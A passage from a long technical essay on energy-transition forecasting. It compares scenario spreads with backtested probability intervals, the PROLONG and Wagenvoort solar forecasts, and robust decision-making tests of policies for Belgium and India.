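The share of scenarios above a given level depends on how many scenarios each team submits, so it is not a probability, although people often treat a scenario spread as if it were a backtested interval. Suppose 20 scenarios out of 100 put solar above 30 per cent. If a team with an optimistic model submits 50 more, 45 of them above 30 per cent, the share rises from 20 per cent to 43 per cent (65 out of 150), although nothing about solar power has changed.

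Some scenarios also cross a threshold because their modellers required it. If a third of a collection starts from a climate target and works backwards, that third will meet the target whatever governments do. Other scenarios stay below a threshold because their modellers limited growth. *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Wagenvoort, 2026), reports that one group of scenarios, run in most of the major models, let renewables' share of electricity rise by at most 1.4 percentage points a year. The actual share has risen faster than that since 2022. Scenarios with the same cap produce similar results, which readers can easily mistake for independent agreement.

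The thesis also shows how hard it is to avoid reading a share of scenarios as a probability. Wagenvoort starts with 1,189 IPCC-vetted scenarios and keeps those whose combined share of solar and wind stays inside the 95 per cent interval of a backtested forecast. About 10 per cent of the scenarios that pass reach net-zero emissions before 2050. The summary presents this as a 10 per cent probability of reaching net zero by then, although the methods section acknowledges that the filter is a classification and not a probability distribution. Discarding scenarios that don't fit the forecast does not turn the rest into a random sample. About 60 to 70 per cent of the scenarios from WITCH and REMIND pass, while most other models' scenarios fail, so the figure depends on what those two teams happened to submit. With a different weighting of the scenarios, it is 18 per cent.

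### The dispute over the IPCC's 2000 scenarios

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions to 2100, built around four storylines about population, the economy and technology. It treated the scenarios as equally valid and gave no probabilities. A year later it used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100, and readers could not tell whether the top of that range was a remote possibility or a fairly likely one.

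Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* in 2001. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who decide how much to spend on limiting warming need to know how likely each outcome is, as well as how bad it would be.
2. If the experts give no probabilities, these people will invent their own, for instance by treating every scenario as equally likely.
3. The experts are better placed to judge the likelihoods.
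4. So the experts should give probabilities and explain that they are judgements.

Schneider illustrated the second premise by combining emissions scenarios with climate models in more than one way. The apparent chance of passing a dangerous level of warming changed with the combination, so a user's answer could depend on a choice made without much thought.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had been among the lead authors of the scenarios, replied in the same journal:

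1. In the natural sciences, probabilities come from the frequency of outcomes in repeated observations or experiments.
2. The century to 2100 will happen only once, and nobody has observed it.
3. Social and economic inputs depend on one another, so analysts can't combine them at will and count the results. Low fertility, for example, rarely goes with high infant mortality.
4. So a probability for a scenario would be expert opinion that looks like a measurement.

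Schneider's third premise is the easiest to attack. Experts on energy have no special knowledge of the politics of the 2070s, and Gambhir and colleagues found that experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow even for costs in their own field. Emissions also depend on how governments respond to the forecast. If it gives a high probability of dangerous warming, governments might act to prevent it, which would make the probability wrong. A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a separate probability for each level of policy, as Burton and colleagues did with their ranges, but someone still has to judge how likely each policy is.

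Grübler and Nakićenović's first premise covers only one meaning of probability. A probability can also express a degree of belief, and we can check a forecaster's beliefs. About 70 per cent of the events that a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance should happen. Their second premise is strong for the whole world economy but weaker for a single technology. Solar power will spread only once, but many other technologies have already spread, and a forecaster can test a method on those. Their third premise is true, but it is a reason to draw dependent inputs together, as Müller and colleagues did with battery costs in successive years, rather than to stop drawing them.

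In 2008, Granger Morgan and David Keith reported that past energy projections had been systematically overconfident, and argued that detailed storylines make this worse. Each added detail makes a story feel more likely, although it makes the story less likely. Suppose a carbon tax has a 50 per cent chance, an expansion of Chinese factories 60 per cent, and a halving of battery prices 50 per cent. If these events are independent, a story containing all three has a 15 per cent chance. A vivid story also makes it harder to think of other routes to the same emissions. Morgan and Keith wanted projections tailored to what a particular decision-maker needs to know.

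People who write storylines can fairly reply that the same experts will be just as overconfident when they supply probabilities, and that a story can alert a planner to an event nobody would have put in a table of parameters. Forecasters can give the probability that a quantity, such as solar output, will exceed a certain level, and still use stories to explore how that might happen. A probability for one exact story is of little use because it will always be close to zero.

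### Explaining instead of projecting

Elder and colleagues would have energy modellers stop offering projections as findings at all. Their case has these steps:

1. A projection deserves trust if people can measure its uncertainty or compare it with what happened.
2. Nobody can fully measure the uncertainty of an energy system, because some of the most important influences can't be written as parameters.
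3. Nobody can compare a projection for 2050 with observations from 2050.
4. People can test an explanation today, using other models, other kinds of evidence or plain argument.
5. So modellers should use projections to find explanations, and publish the explanations.

If a model builds 20 to 50 per cent more onshore wind when the government covers some of the investors' risk, Elder and colleagues would not want the modeller to tell the public that such a policy will increase wind capacity by 20 to 50 per cent, or that governments should adopt it. They recommend reporting that covering risk lowers interest rates, which makes wind farms cheaper to finance. An economist who has never seen the model can check this. Elder and colleagues also point out that unearned trust in models does harm whether the models overestimate a technology or underestimate it. Modelled pathways have relied heavily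 on hydrogen, biofuels and carbon capture, whose growth depends on things the models only partly represent, while solar panels and batteries have repeatedly done better than expected.

The third premise is true of each projection but not of the method behind it. We can give a method the data available in 2005 and compare its projections for 2025 with what happened. Elder and colleagues themselves cite comparisons that found large differences between past projections and later events. If a poor record counts against a method, a good record should count in its favour.

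Explanations also don't give the size of an effect. A company planning power lines to windy regions needs to know whether a policy will add 2 per cent or 50 per cent to wind capacity, and the interest-rate explanation is consistent with either figure. Elder and colleagues want decisions to draw on many kinds of evidence, including models, but someone eventually has to supply a number. Their advice is soundest for large optimising models with no record of successful forecasts.

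DeCarolis and colleagues want the EIA's long-term outlooks to describe how the energy system might realistically change under stated assumptions. This goes further than Elder and colleagues would allow, but not as far as Schneider wanted. They acknowledge that NEMS, the EIA's current model, can explore uncertainty only through separate scenarios. The EIA's eleven cases therefore form a scenario spread, even though one agency designed them all.

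### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

A backtest is most useful when it reaches as far ahead as the forecast does. This is difficult for a young technology because its early growth contains almost no information about where it will stop. The logistic curve with a ceiling K is:

S(t) = K / (1 + exp(−α(t − t₀)))

Long before the midpoint t₀, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the curve is approximately:

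S(t) ≈ K exp(−αt₀) × exp(αt)

The data then reveal the growth rate α and the product K exp(−αt₀), but not K itself. If the ceiling doubles and the midpoint moves later by ln 2/α, the product stays the same. With α at 0.3 a year, that is a delay of only 2.3 years. Here are two such curves, with invented ceilings of 20 and 40 per cent of electricity:

| Year | Ceiling 20% | Ceiling 40% |
|---|---|---|
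| 0 | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| 5 | 0.95% | 0.97% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| 15 | 10% | 13% |
| 25 | 19% | 36% |

In year 10 the curves still differ by only about 10 per cent, which one generous subsidy or one cloudy year could hide. By year 25, one is nearly twice the other.

S-curves fitted to early data tended to underestimate the ceiling in simulations by Wagenvoort, who generated 10,000 noisy curves with a known ceiling and fitted each one using only the data up to 5 per cent of that ceiling. The median estimate was about 40 per cent of the true ceiling, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 20 to 55 per cent. With non-linear least squares, a standard fitting method that did not suit the noise in these data, the median was about 70 per cent, but the middle half ran from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it. The bias lasted until 30 to 40 per cent of the curve was visible. Estimates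 of the growth rate were about right throughout, so a forecast from early data can stay close to actual adoption for years before it falls short.

The bias is regular enough to correct. Wagenvoort simulates curves with the same growth rate and noise as the real data, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short, and raises the real estimate by the same proportion. This removes most of the bias in simulations with little noise. But the real solar data are about five times as noisy as those simulations, and on the corrected curve, capacity grows from 1,852 GW in 2024 to 9,035 GW in 2030. That would take about 1,200 GW of new panels a year, while the IEA forecasts 600 to 720 GW. Wagenvoort offers the 9,035 GW figure only as an illustration of the method, and it should be read that way.

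### PROLONG: learning from countries

Jakhmola and colleagues deal with the problem by estimating peak growth instead of the ceiling. A logistic curve grows fastest at its midpoint, where it adds αK/4 a year. With α at 0.3, that is 1.5 percentage points a year for the 20 per cent ceiling. Many countries have already passed their first peak in solar or wind growth, so researchers can measure it. The distribution of peak growth across countries has been fairly stable over time, whereas estimates of the ceiling keep changing as new data arrive.

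Adoption within countries also doesn't follow neat S-curves. After the initial acceleration, many countries settle into a long period of fairly steady growth, broken by bursts that often follow a policy change. Someone who fits a single S-curve during a lull will conclude that the market is full.

The forecasting model, called PROLONG, works in these steps:

1. Find the year in which each country's growth became consistent, and discard the erratic years before it. For solar this happens at a median of 1 per cent of national electricity.
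2. Simulate 13,000 virtual worlds, each with 150 countries of realistic sizes. Each country starts in a different year and follows an S-curve with one or two bursts of growth, plus noise.
3. Cut off each world's history at several dates, and record the growth rates and peak growth of the countries that were already past halfway.
4. Train a set of decision trees to predict the whole world's growth from these partial national records.
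5. Give the trained program the real national records, and get a range for global growth.

The researchers then tested it on data up to 2015. These are the forecasts for 2023, as shares of the world's electricity:

| Method | Solar | Onshore wind |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 12% | 13% |
| Single logistic curve | 1.5% | 5% |
| PROLONG, median | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| PROLONG, middle half | 3.6–6.3% | 7.1–8.8% |
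| Actual | 5.3% | 7.0% |

PROLONG did much better than the simpler methods, and it also beat them on nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Computational “time machine” shows solar and wind on track for 2°C target*, Jakhmola says that the model "correctly predicts what has happened since" 2015. The wind result fell just below the middle half of the range. Results should fall outside the middle half of a range half the time, so this miss isn't a failure, and one or two hits or misses prove little.

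PROLONG's median forecast is that solar will supply 21 per cent of the world's electricity in 2050. The interquartile range (the middle half) is 15 to 29 per cent, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are 10 and 47 per cent. Jakhmola describes this kind of result as "the most probable outcome", given past data and the virtual worlds. In a distribution with a long upper tail like this one, though, the most likely value is usually below the median. The probabilities also depend on the range of virtual worlds the researchers chose to simulate.

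PROLONG's forecast still has a ceiling, too. Its median path reaches 19.6 per cent in 2040 and gains only about one point in the following decade, because it levels off at about 21 per cent. Jakhmola and colleagues warn against treating that ceiling as a firm estimate, and the 2050 median can't be any firmer because it depends on the ceiling.

### Wagenvoort: learning from other technologies

Wagenvoort's forecast draws on the histories of 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, chosen from 1,362 data series. Each had reached at least 80 per cent of its estimated ceiling, so the outcome was known. After rescaling for size and speed, their growth paths look much alike, and a slightly lopsided S-curve explains about 93 per cent of the variation:

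dY/dt = αY [1 − (Y/K)^β]

Y is the amount in use. With β = 1 this is the logistic curve. Wagenvoort sets β to 2/3 for every technology, which puts the fastest growth at about 46 per cent of the ceiling instead of 50 and makes the slowdown more gradual.

The method is Bayesian. It starts with a wide range of possible ceilings, growth rates, midpoints and noise levels, then gives more weight to the combinations that fit the technology's own record. The weighted combinations produce a range of possible adoption curves instead of just one.

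For the backtests, Wagenvoort stopped each record when the technology had reached 5, 10, 25 or 50 per cent of its ceiling and forecast the rest. Wagenvoort describes the typical error from the 5 per cent stage as within a factor of two, but the median error in the thesis's table is 0.90 in natural logarithms, a factor of about 2.5. The factor falls to about 2.1 for forecasts made at the 10 per cent stage and 1.4 for those made at the 50 per cent stage.

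Wagenvoort checked the intervals by finding the percentile of the forecast range at which each real outcome fell. If the ranges are right, a tenth of outcomes should fall below the 10th percentile, half below the 50th, and so on. Forecasters call a method that passes this test calibrated. In forecasts from the 5 per cent stage, the worst gap between the expected and actual shares was 30 percentage points, mainly because too many technologies grew faster than the upper part of the range allowed. Wagenvoort then stretched the ranges, especially at the top, until the worst gap fell to about 14 points. Leaving out any one technology hardly changed the result, so no single case is responsible for the improvement. With a gap of 14 points, a stated 70 per cent chance could still really be 56 or 84.

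Only 68 technologies had enough data for a forecast from the 5 per cent stage, which limits what such a test can show. An interval that really covered 90 per cent of outcomes would miss about 7 of them, but anything from 2 to 12 misses would be unsurprising. An interval that really covered 85 per cent would miss about 10, so we could not reliably distinguish the two with this test.

For solar, the method gives a median of about 80 petawatt-hours (PWh, a thousand terawatt-hours) a year in 2050, with a 90 per cent interval from 13 to 470. The stretching roughly doubled the interval's upper end. More sceptical starting assumptions lower the median to about 63 PWh, and letting the ceiling grow with energy demand lowers it to about 60.

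This forecast calls for caution because it starts from an earlier stage than any in the main backtest. Wagenvoort estimates that solar has reached about 2 per cent of its ceiling. The 120 technologies are also all successes, since a technology that stalled early never became mature. For nuclear power, the same method, using data up to 1974, gave a median for 2024 more than four times the actual figure, because it did not account for the accidents and tighter rules that followed. The actual figure was still within the lower part of the 95 per cent interval.

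### The two forecasts on one scale

PROLONG's result is a share of electricity and Wagenvoort's is an amount of energy, so comparing them requires a figure for total electricity generation in 2050. The world generated 31 PWh in 2024. Suppose it generates 60 PWh in 2050, about twice as much.

The 80 PWh also needs converting to generation, because it measures useful energy, which is what remains after losses in the grid and in people's appliances. Wagenvoort assumes that 87 per cent of generated electricity reaches users and that 90 per cent of this becomes useful, so 80 PWh of useful energy requires about 102 PWh of generation. The thesis understates the increase because it compares the 80 PWh directly with the 31 PWh generated in 2024.

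| Solar generation in 2050, PWh | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROLONG, if the world generates 60 PWh | 6 | 12 | 28 |
| PROLONG, if the world generates 90 PWh | 9 | 19 | 42 |
| Wagenvoort | 17 | 102 | 600 |

The table uses 90 per cent intervals throughout. PROLONG's interquartile range of 15 to 29 per cent leaves out half of the outcomes, while Wagenvoort's range of 13 to 470 PWh leaves out a tenth, so comparing the two would make PROLONG look far more certain than it is. When both are 90 per cent intervals, the top of PROLONG's is still only about 5 times the bottom, compared with 36 times for Wagenvoort's.

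If total generation in 2050 is 60 PWh, the medians differ by a factor of eight. They would match only if the world generated about 490 PWh that year, nearly 16 times as much as in 2024. Wagenvoort's forecast gives a 5 per cent chance that solar will generate less than 17 PWh in 2050. PROLONG gives nearly 75 per cent if total generation is 60 PWh, and still about 40 per cent if it is 90 PWh.

The top of Wagenvoort's range is nearly six times the useful energy the world consumes today. The main version of the method doesn't cap solar at energy demand, so the highest values are no more realistic than the 212-fold growth in the delay equation.

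### How both can pass their tests

One reason is that the tests of solar itself cover much less time than the forecasts do. PROLONG's solar backtests begin in 2014 at the earliest, and Wagenvoort's begins in 2010. In that period solar was growing almost exponentially, and the ceiling hardly affected the results. The invented curves with ceilings of 20 and 40 per cent would both pass a ten-year test that began in year 0.

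The methods are also based on different cases. Jakhmola and colleagues measure solar's share of electricity and study countries where its growth has already steadied. Wagenvoort measures the amount of energy and studies technologies that grew until they had filled their markets. For solar, that market could include much of the energy that oil and gas now supply. On PROLONG's median path, solar had already reached a quarter of its ceiling by 2023, while in Wagenvoort's analysis it has barely started growing toward its ceiling.

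Two methods can both be calibrated over the right period and still give different probabilities for the same event. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days in a town. One forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day. Another watches the sky and gives 90 per cent on a quarter of days and 10 per cent on the rest. If it rains on 90 per cent of the days given the higher forecast and 10 per cent of the others, both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, yet on a cloudy morning one gives 30 per cent and the other 90. The second forecaster is more useful, but checking calibration alone doesn't show this. A test must also measure how narrow the forecasts are and how close they come to the outcome. It needs many cases, and few exist for the growth of a new energy source over 25 years.

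Both backtests were also slightly easier than real forecasting. Jakhmola and colleagues tried three versions of PROLONG for each technology and kept the one that did best in the tests. Wagenvoort chose β after looking at the complete histories of the 120 technologies. Neither choice is improper, but a forecaster in 2010 would not have had the test results or the complete histories.

The probability attached to each 2050 interval applies only if solar behaves like the cases the interval's designers chose.

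### When to print a median, and what to print with it

A median is useful when readers need one number, the results form a single group, and overestimates and underestimates would do about equal harm. It is most useful over short periods, because the range of results tends to widen over time. PROLONG's 95th percentile for solar is about twice its 5th percentile in 2030 and nearly five times its 5th percentile in 2050.

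The median can also be a baseline for judging a target. At the 2023 climate conference, more than 130 countries pledged to triple renewable capacity by 2030. For solar, this implies supplying about 19 per cent of the world's electricity, just above PROLONG's 95th percentile of 18 per cent. Jessica Jewell, one of PROLONG's designers, told Chalmers University of Technology that the pledge "would require everything to go extremely well in all countries". Her comment is a fair reading of a low probability. Growth would have to depart far from past experience, and governments can choose to make it do so.

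When errors have unequal costs, the median is the wrong number to plan for. If a grid company loses three times as much for each gigawatt of solar it failed to prepare for as for each gigawatt of capacity it built and didn't need, its expected loss is lowest when it plans for the 75th percentile, because 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. On PROLONG's figures, it should prepare for solar to supply 29 per cent of electricity, rather than the median of 21 per cent.

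Anyone who prints a median should print these beside it:

- the 5th and 95th percentiles, or another stated pair, with the same pair for every forecast in the comparison
- the unit, and the total behind any percentage
- whether the range is a scenario spread, a model-run range or a backtested interval
- the policies and other conditions that it takes for granted
- for a backtested interval, the number of cases, how many years ahead the tests looked, how often the outcomes fell inside, and whether the forecaster widened the interval afterwards
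- any other tested forecast that gives a very different answer.

Forecasters are most likely to leave out the last item, since it makes their own work look less certain. Averaging the two forecasts would be a poor substitute, because the average of PROLONG's 12 PWh and Wagenvoort's 102 PWh is 57 PWh, twice PROLONG's 95th percentile and little more than half of Wagenvoort's median.

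## Testing policies across the range

Governments have to decide on power lines, subsidies and coal plants long before anyone knows whether solar will generate 12 or 102 PWh in 2050. They usually pick a forecast and look for the policy that does best if the forecast is right. An analyst can also start with the policies and ask which would still work if the forecast were wrong. If a grid plan does well at both 12 and 102 PWh, the planners don't need to know which figure is more accurate.

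Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes argued for this change of question in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book from the research institute RAND. The book is about deep uncertainty, where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, which model to use, what probabilities to give its inputs or how to value the outcomes. The conflicting forecasts from PROLONG and Wagenvoort fit this description.

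Definitions of a robust policy differ slightly. In the RAND book, a strategy is robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. Burton and colleagues call a policy robust if it still achieves its objectives. A policy that misses its target in most futures can therefore be robust by RAND's definition if every alternative does worse, but not by Burton and colleagues' definition.

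### Three policies and three criteria

Suppose a government is choosing between three policies, and the cost of each depends on lead times. These are invented costs, in billions of dollars:

| Policy | Fast | Middling | Slow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 100 | 56.7 |
| B | 45 | 55 | 75 | 58.3 |
| C | 61 | 61 | 62 | 61.3 |

An analyst who considers the three futures equally likely and wants the lowest average cost would choose A, while one who wants the lowest worst-case cost would choose C, which never costs more than 62.

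A third analyst might look at regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy for that future. With slow lead times, for example, C is best at 62, so the regret of choosing A is 100 − 62 = 38.

| Policy | Fast | Middling | Slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| B | 25 | 5 | 13 | 25 |
| C | 41 | 11 | 0 | 41 |

B has the smallest maximum regret, although it is not the cheapest policy in any of the three futures.

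Analysts of energy policy often use a simpler measure, the share of futures in which a policy meets a target. If the target is to spend at most 62, C meets it in all three futures, and A and B each meet it in two. If the limit is about 3 per cent lower, at 60, C drops from first place to last because it fails in every future, while A and B still succeed in two.

Maximum regret has a different weakness, because it depends on which policies the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst adds a policy D that costs 5, 90 and 150. D is not the best choice on any of these criteria, but adding it raises B's regret with fast lead times from 25 to 40, because D would have cost only 5 in that case. A's largest regret is still 38, so A now has the smallest maximum regret.

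The right criterion depends on the decision-maker's circumstances as well as the costs. The mean suits a government that makes many similar decisions and can absorb a bad result. The worst case matters more if a cost of 100 would bankrupt the electricity company. Analysts should therefore state the criterion, any threshold and the policies they compared, just as they would state a discount rate. They should also say whether another reasonable criterion would have led to a different policy.

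They can also work out what someone would have to believe to prefer each policy. Let p be the probability of slow lead times, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. The expected costs are then:

A: 35 + 65p

B: 50 + 25p

C: 61 + p

Policy A is cheapest if p is below 37.5 per cent, B if p is between 37.5 and about 46 per cent, and C if p is higher. A minister who puts p at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 30 per cent should therefore both choose A, even though their estimates differ by a factor of three.

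### Robust decision making

The method that Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed is called robust decision making. It works roughly as follows:

1. The people involved list the policies they could adopt, the uncertainties they can't control, the measures by which they will judge the results, and the relationships that connect all these, usually in the form of a computer model.
2. Analysts generate a large collection of plausible futures, from hundreds to millions, and run every policy in each one.
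3. They search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails.
4. The people involved compare the policies' weaknesses and decide which they can accept.
5. Everyone looks for changes that would remove the worst weaknesses, and the analysts test the new policies in the same way.

Testing policies across the range, like producing a forecast range, involves running a model many times. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that each run tests the policy rather than describing a best-estimate future. An engineer might similarly test a bridge with a heavy load without claiming that such a load is likely. The futures tested therefore have to be plausible, but nobody has to agree on their probability.

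The RAND team applied the method to global sustainable development. They rejected several candidate strategies before finding one that did well across a wide range of futures, judged by four different sets of values. The strategy sets ten-year milestones for environmental performance and adjusts policy every year to reach them, unless the cost becomes too high. The team then asked RAND experts, who stood in for people with opposing views, to imagine surprises, and tested the strategy against those too. They presented the exercise as a demonstration, not as policy advice.

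Robust strategies are often adaptive. In the invented example, the government might start with policy A, measure how long the first projects take, and switch to C if they are slow. Suppose this costs 22, 52 and 72 in the three futures, including the cost of switching. The mean is 48.7 and the largest regret is 10, so the adaptive policy beats A, B and C on both criteria. Its advantage depends on the government noticing the delay early enough and being willing to change course.

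### Scenario discovery

Thousands of runs are too many to read through to find out why a policy failed, so scenario discovery uses a computer search to find a short description of the failures. The description gives limits on a few inputs, such as "lead time above two years and discount rate above 8 per cent", which together mark out a box in the space of all inputs.

Two measures show how well a box describes the failures:

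coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box

For example, suppose a country's plan works only if solar capacity grows at least 15-fold in ten years. In the nine-run grid for the delay equation, four runs fall short: all three with a reinvestment rate r of 0.3, and the one that combines r = 0.5 with a lead time τ of three years. Here are four boxes an analyst might draw:

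| Box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 3 | 3 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| r = 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 75% | 100% |
| r ≤ 0.5 and τ ≥ 1.75 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| r ≤ 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 100% | 67% |

Widening the box from r = 0.3 to r ≤ 0.5 captures every failure but also includes two successful runs. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) notes that this trade-off is common. A planner who wants to avoid every failure needs high coverage, while one who wants a reliable warning sign needs high density.

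In a presentation on the method, Lempert gives 75 per cent density and 82 per cent coverage as example figures, and adds interpretability as a third measure. Two boxes, one for r = 0.3 and another for r = 0.5 with τ = 3, would describe the failures in the grid perfectly. With thirty inputs, though, a perfect description might need dozens of boxes, too many for a minister to remember.

Analysts mostly use one of two algorithms. The patient rule induction method starts with a box containing every run and repeatedly trims off the thin slice whose removal most raises the density of failures. A classification tree splits the runs on one input at a time, like the decision trees that Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte used. Both produce boxes with sides parallel to the input axes, so they describe failures less well when the boundary between success and failure runs diagonally, as it does in the grid.

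Analysts can also search for the policy choices that prevent failure. *Designing robust energy policy packages under deep uncertainty* (Rodriguez Matas, Wild and colleagues, 2026) does this for Spain. It uses scenario discovery to find the most influential policy instruments, then builds a package step by step, checking how well it limits bad outcomes on several measures at once.

### A thousand bad futures for Belgium

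In *Identifying dealbreakers and robust policies for the energy transition amid unexpected events*, Coppitters, Wiest and colleagues (2026) tested energy policies for Belgium against events that planners tend to ignore. Imports of electrofuels (fuels made from electricity, such as hydrogen and ammonia) might stop. The public might resist solar panels, wind turbines or home renovation. Demand might jump, or new kinds of nuclear reactor might never arrive.

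The team described these events with 46 inputs, most of which can take a different value in 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050. They chose 1,000 combinations spread evenly over the possibilities and ran each one through a cost-optimising model of Belgium's whole energy system. They counted a future as feasible if the country stayed within a carbon budget of 1.5 billion tonnes at an acceptable cost.

The first test gave the model full information about each future from the start. If the transition fails even with perfect foresight, no early decision could have prevented the failure. A classification tree then showed what these failures had in common. With carbon capture and storage available, 99.9 per cent of futures were feasible. Without it, the transition failed whenever electrofuel imports stopped completely by 2050, or when they were very low and energy demand rose by more than 14 per cent.

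The team then set aside the futures that had failed and repeated the exercise with limited foresight. They fixed Belgium's decisions for 2030, revealed events five years at a time, and let the model respond as well as it could. The share of feasible futures depended on the 2030 decision:

| Decision for 2030 | Feasible futures | Cost if nothing goes wrong (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Build renewables as fast as possible | 85% | 954 |
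| Cheapest plan, assuming no surprises | 73% | 926 |
| Delay renewables | 72% | 940 |
| Invest early in hydrogen | 71% | 993 |
| Close nuclear plants | 59% | 971 |

Building early helps partly because protesters can't block solar panels that are already in place. Some futures were feasible with perfect foresight but failed without it, and resistance to solar was one of the three main reasons.

The ranking seems more robust than the percentages. Coppitters, Wiest and colleagues (2025) released an earlier version of the study under the same title. It had a stricter cost limit, emissions limits that fell in a straight line instead of a total budget, and a much smaller role for carbon capture. The order of the five decisions was the same, but the shares ran from 93 per cent for fast renewables to 42 per cent for closing nuclear plants. Early investment in hydrogen scored 22 points below the cheapest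 plan in that version and only 2 points below it in the later one. The main threat in the earlier version was the loss of electrofuel imports. The loss of carbon capture became a main threat as well only after the team changed what carbon capture could do.

The shares are not probabilities either, because the team sampled most inputs evenly across six levels, from no disruption to complete disruption. The average future therefore has about half the maximum disruption of every kind. Coppitters and colleagues acknowledge that they left out favourable events and that their cost limit is subjective.

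The winning policy also assumes that solar can be built quickly. It gives Belgium 104 GW of solar by 2030, nearly four times the 28 GW in the cheapest plan, and the model sets no explicit limit on how fast capacity can grow. If lead times or a shortage of installers made 104 GW impossible, the 85 per cent figure would apply to a policy that nobody could carry out.

### Five policy packages for India

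Burton and colleagues used their emulators of FTT:Power to run a similar test for India, where earlier scenarios had differed widely. They combined three instruments, each at the middle of its range:

- **A partial phase-out**, which halves the coal, gas and oil capacity that investors would otherwise add.
- **Subsidies**, which pay 15 dollars per megawatt-hour for solar and 20 for wind, and cover 10 to 30 per cent of the upfront cost of nuclear power, biomass, geothermal power, pumped storage and carbon capture.
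- **A carbon price**, which rises from 31 dollars a tonne in 2022 to 345 in 2050.

The five packages were current policy alone, subsidies with a carbon price, a phase-out with a carbon price, a phase-out with subsidies, and all three instruments together. The researchers then counted how often each package met three targets for 2030:

1. Renewables, excluding nuclear power and large hydropower, reach a 55 per cent share. India's Central Electricity Authority projects 53 to 55 per cent.
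2. The average cost of generating electricity is no higher than 68 dollars per unit, the model's projection for 2030 under current policy.
3. Power-sector emissions stay below 1,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 30 per cent less than in 2024.

They grouped the futures by whether lead times, demand growth, cannibalisation and discount rates were in the lower or upper half of their ranges. Within each group, they varied the other technical and economic inputs over their full ranges.

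With slow lead times, every package did badly. The packages rarely met the targets for renewables and emissions, and they met the cost target only when discount rates were low. This is partly because a solar farm in the slow group takes 1.75 to 3 years to build and waits another 6 to 12 months for the grid, which leaves time for only one or two rounds of building in five years.

With fast lead times, the packages differed much more. Current policy met all the targets in a small share of runs, but only when cannibalisation was low. Subsidies with a carbon price met the targets for renewables and emissions in more than 60 per cent of runs only when demand growth, discount rates and cannibalisation were all low. The packages with a phase-out were much less sensitive to these conditions, although high cannibalisation made every package less successful.

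The packages ranked differently on the cost target. Those with a carbon price missed it in every run, and subsidies with a phase-out met it most often. The results for those subsidies were still sensitive to discount rates, because most of the spending on solar and wind farms comes at the start.

A separate test covered only capacity. The Central Electricity Authority projects 393 GW of solar and onshore wind in 2030. Few runs reached this under current policy or a partial phase-out, even with favourable inputs. Subsidies raised median capacity more when combined with a phase-out.

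### Why the phase-out held up better

A subsidy changes how the costs of competing technologies compare, so its effect depends on everything else in that comparison. A partial phase-out halves whatever fossil-fuel construction would have gone ahead based on cost.

The preference formula from FTT:Power shows the difference. Suppose that coal costs 50 dollars per megawatt-hour, solar costs 52, and σ is 24. Burton and colleagues add the income lost to cannibalisation to solar's cost, so suppose that high cannibalisation raises the 52 to 70. If the preferences translate directly into new plants, coal's share of them is:

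| Policy | Low cannibalisation | High cannibalisation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 70% | 18 points |
| Subsidy of 15 dollars | 37% | 55% | 18 points |
| Partial phase-out | 26% | 35% | 9 points |

The subsidy lowers coal's share but leaves it as exposed to cannibalisation as before. The phase-out lowers the share further and halves the exposure.

Emissions in 2050 follow a similar pattern. Under current policy, emissions from India's power sector range from zero to 5,500 million tonnes a year, nearly four times the 2024 level. With a partial phase-out, the range is zero to 3,000 million tonnes. Median emissions are also lower and depend less on how fast demand grows.

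The top of the range falls by 45 per cent, which is close to what halving fossil-fuel construction would suggest. Much of the narrowing therefore follows from how the researchers defined the policy. In FTT:Power, the government enforces the phase-out in every future, including those in which demand soars and solar farms are late. A real government would be under the most pressure to approve new coal plants in those futures. The test shows that a phase-out is robust to costs and lead times, but only on the assumption that India keeps to it.

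### Weaknesses of the Indian test

The test relies on one model structure, so it shares FTT:Power's weaknesses, including a cost comparison that may favour renewables. Burton and colleagues also point out that the model assumes cannibalisation depends only on the market share of renewables, whereas some studies have found that carbon taxes cause less of it than subsidies do. If that is right, the test is biased against the packages with a carbon price.

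The wide input ranges may also make strict policy look better than it is, as Burton and colleagues acknowledge. In the example above, cannibalisation can raise solar's cost by 18 dollars, and the phase-out's advantage in exposure is 9 points. If cannibalisation could raise the cost by only 2 dollars, the advantage would be about 1 point. Nobody knows which case is closer to India's, because cannibalisation has hardly been measured outside Europe and the United States.

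The thresholds also affect the scores. A run in which renewables reach 54 per cent fails the 55 per cent target, just like one in which they reach 20. Burton and colleagues define this target as a share of generation, but the official projection and their own results for India refer to capacity. If solar and wind farms run at 20 per cent of their full output on average and other plants at 60 per cent, a 55 per cent share of capacity supplies only 29 per cent of the electricity.

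The cost target has a similar problem. The paper gives it as 68 dollars per gigajoule, but the intended unit is probably the megawatt-hour, since 68 dollars per gigajoule is about 245 dollars per megawatt-hour, several times the usual cost of electricity from a new plant. Because the target equals the projected cost under current policy, any package that raises the average cost tends to miss it. A carbon price raises that cost by design, although the government could return the revenue to consumers. With a target 20 per cent higher, packages with a carbon price might have scored much better.

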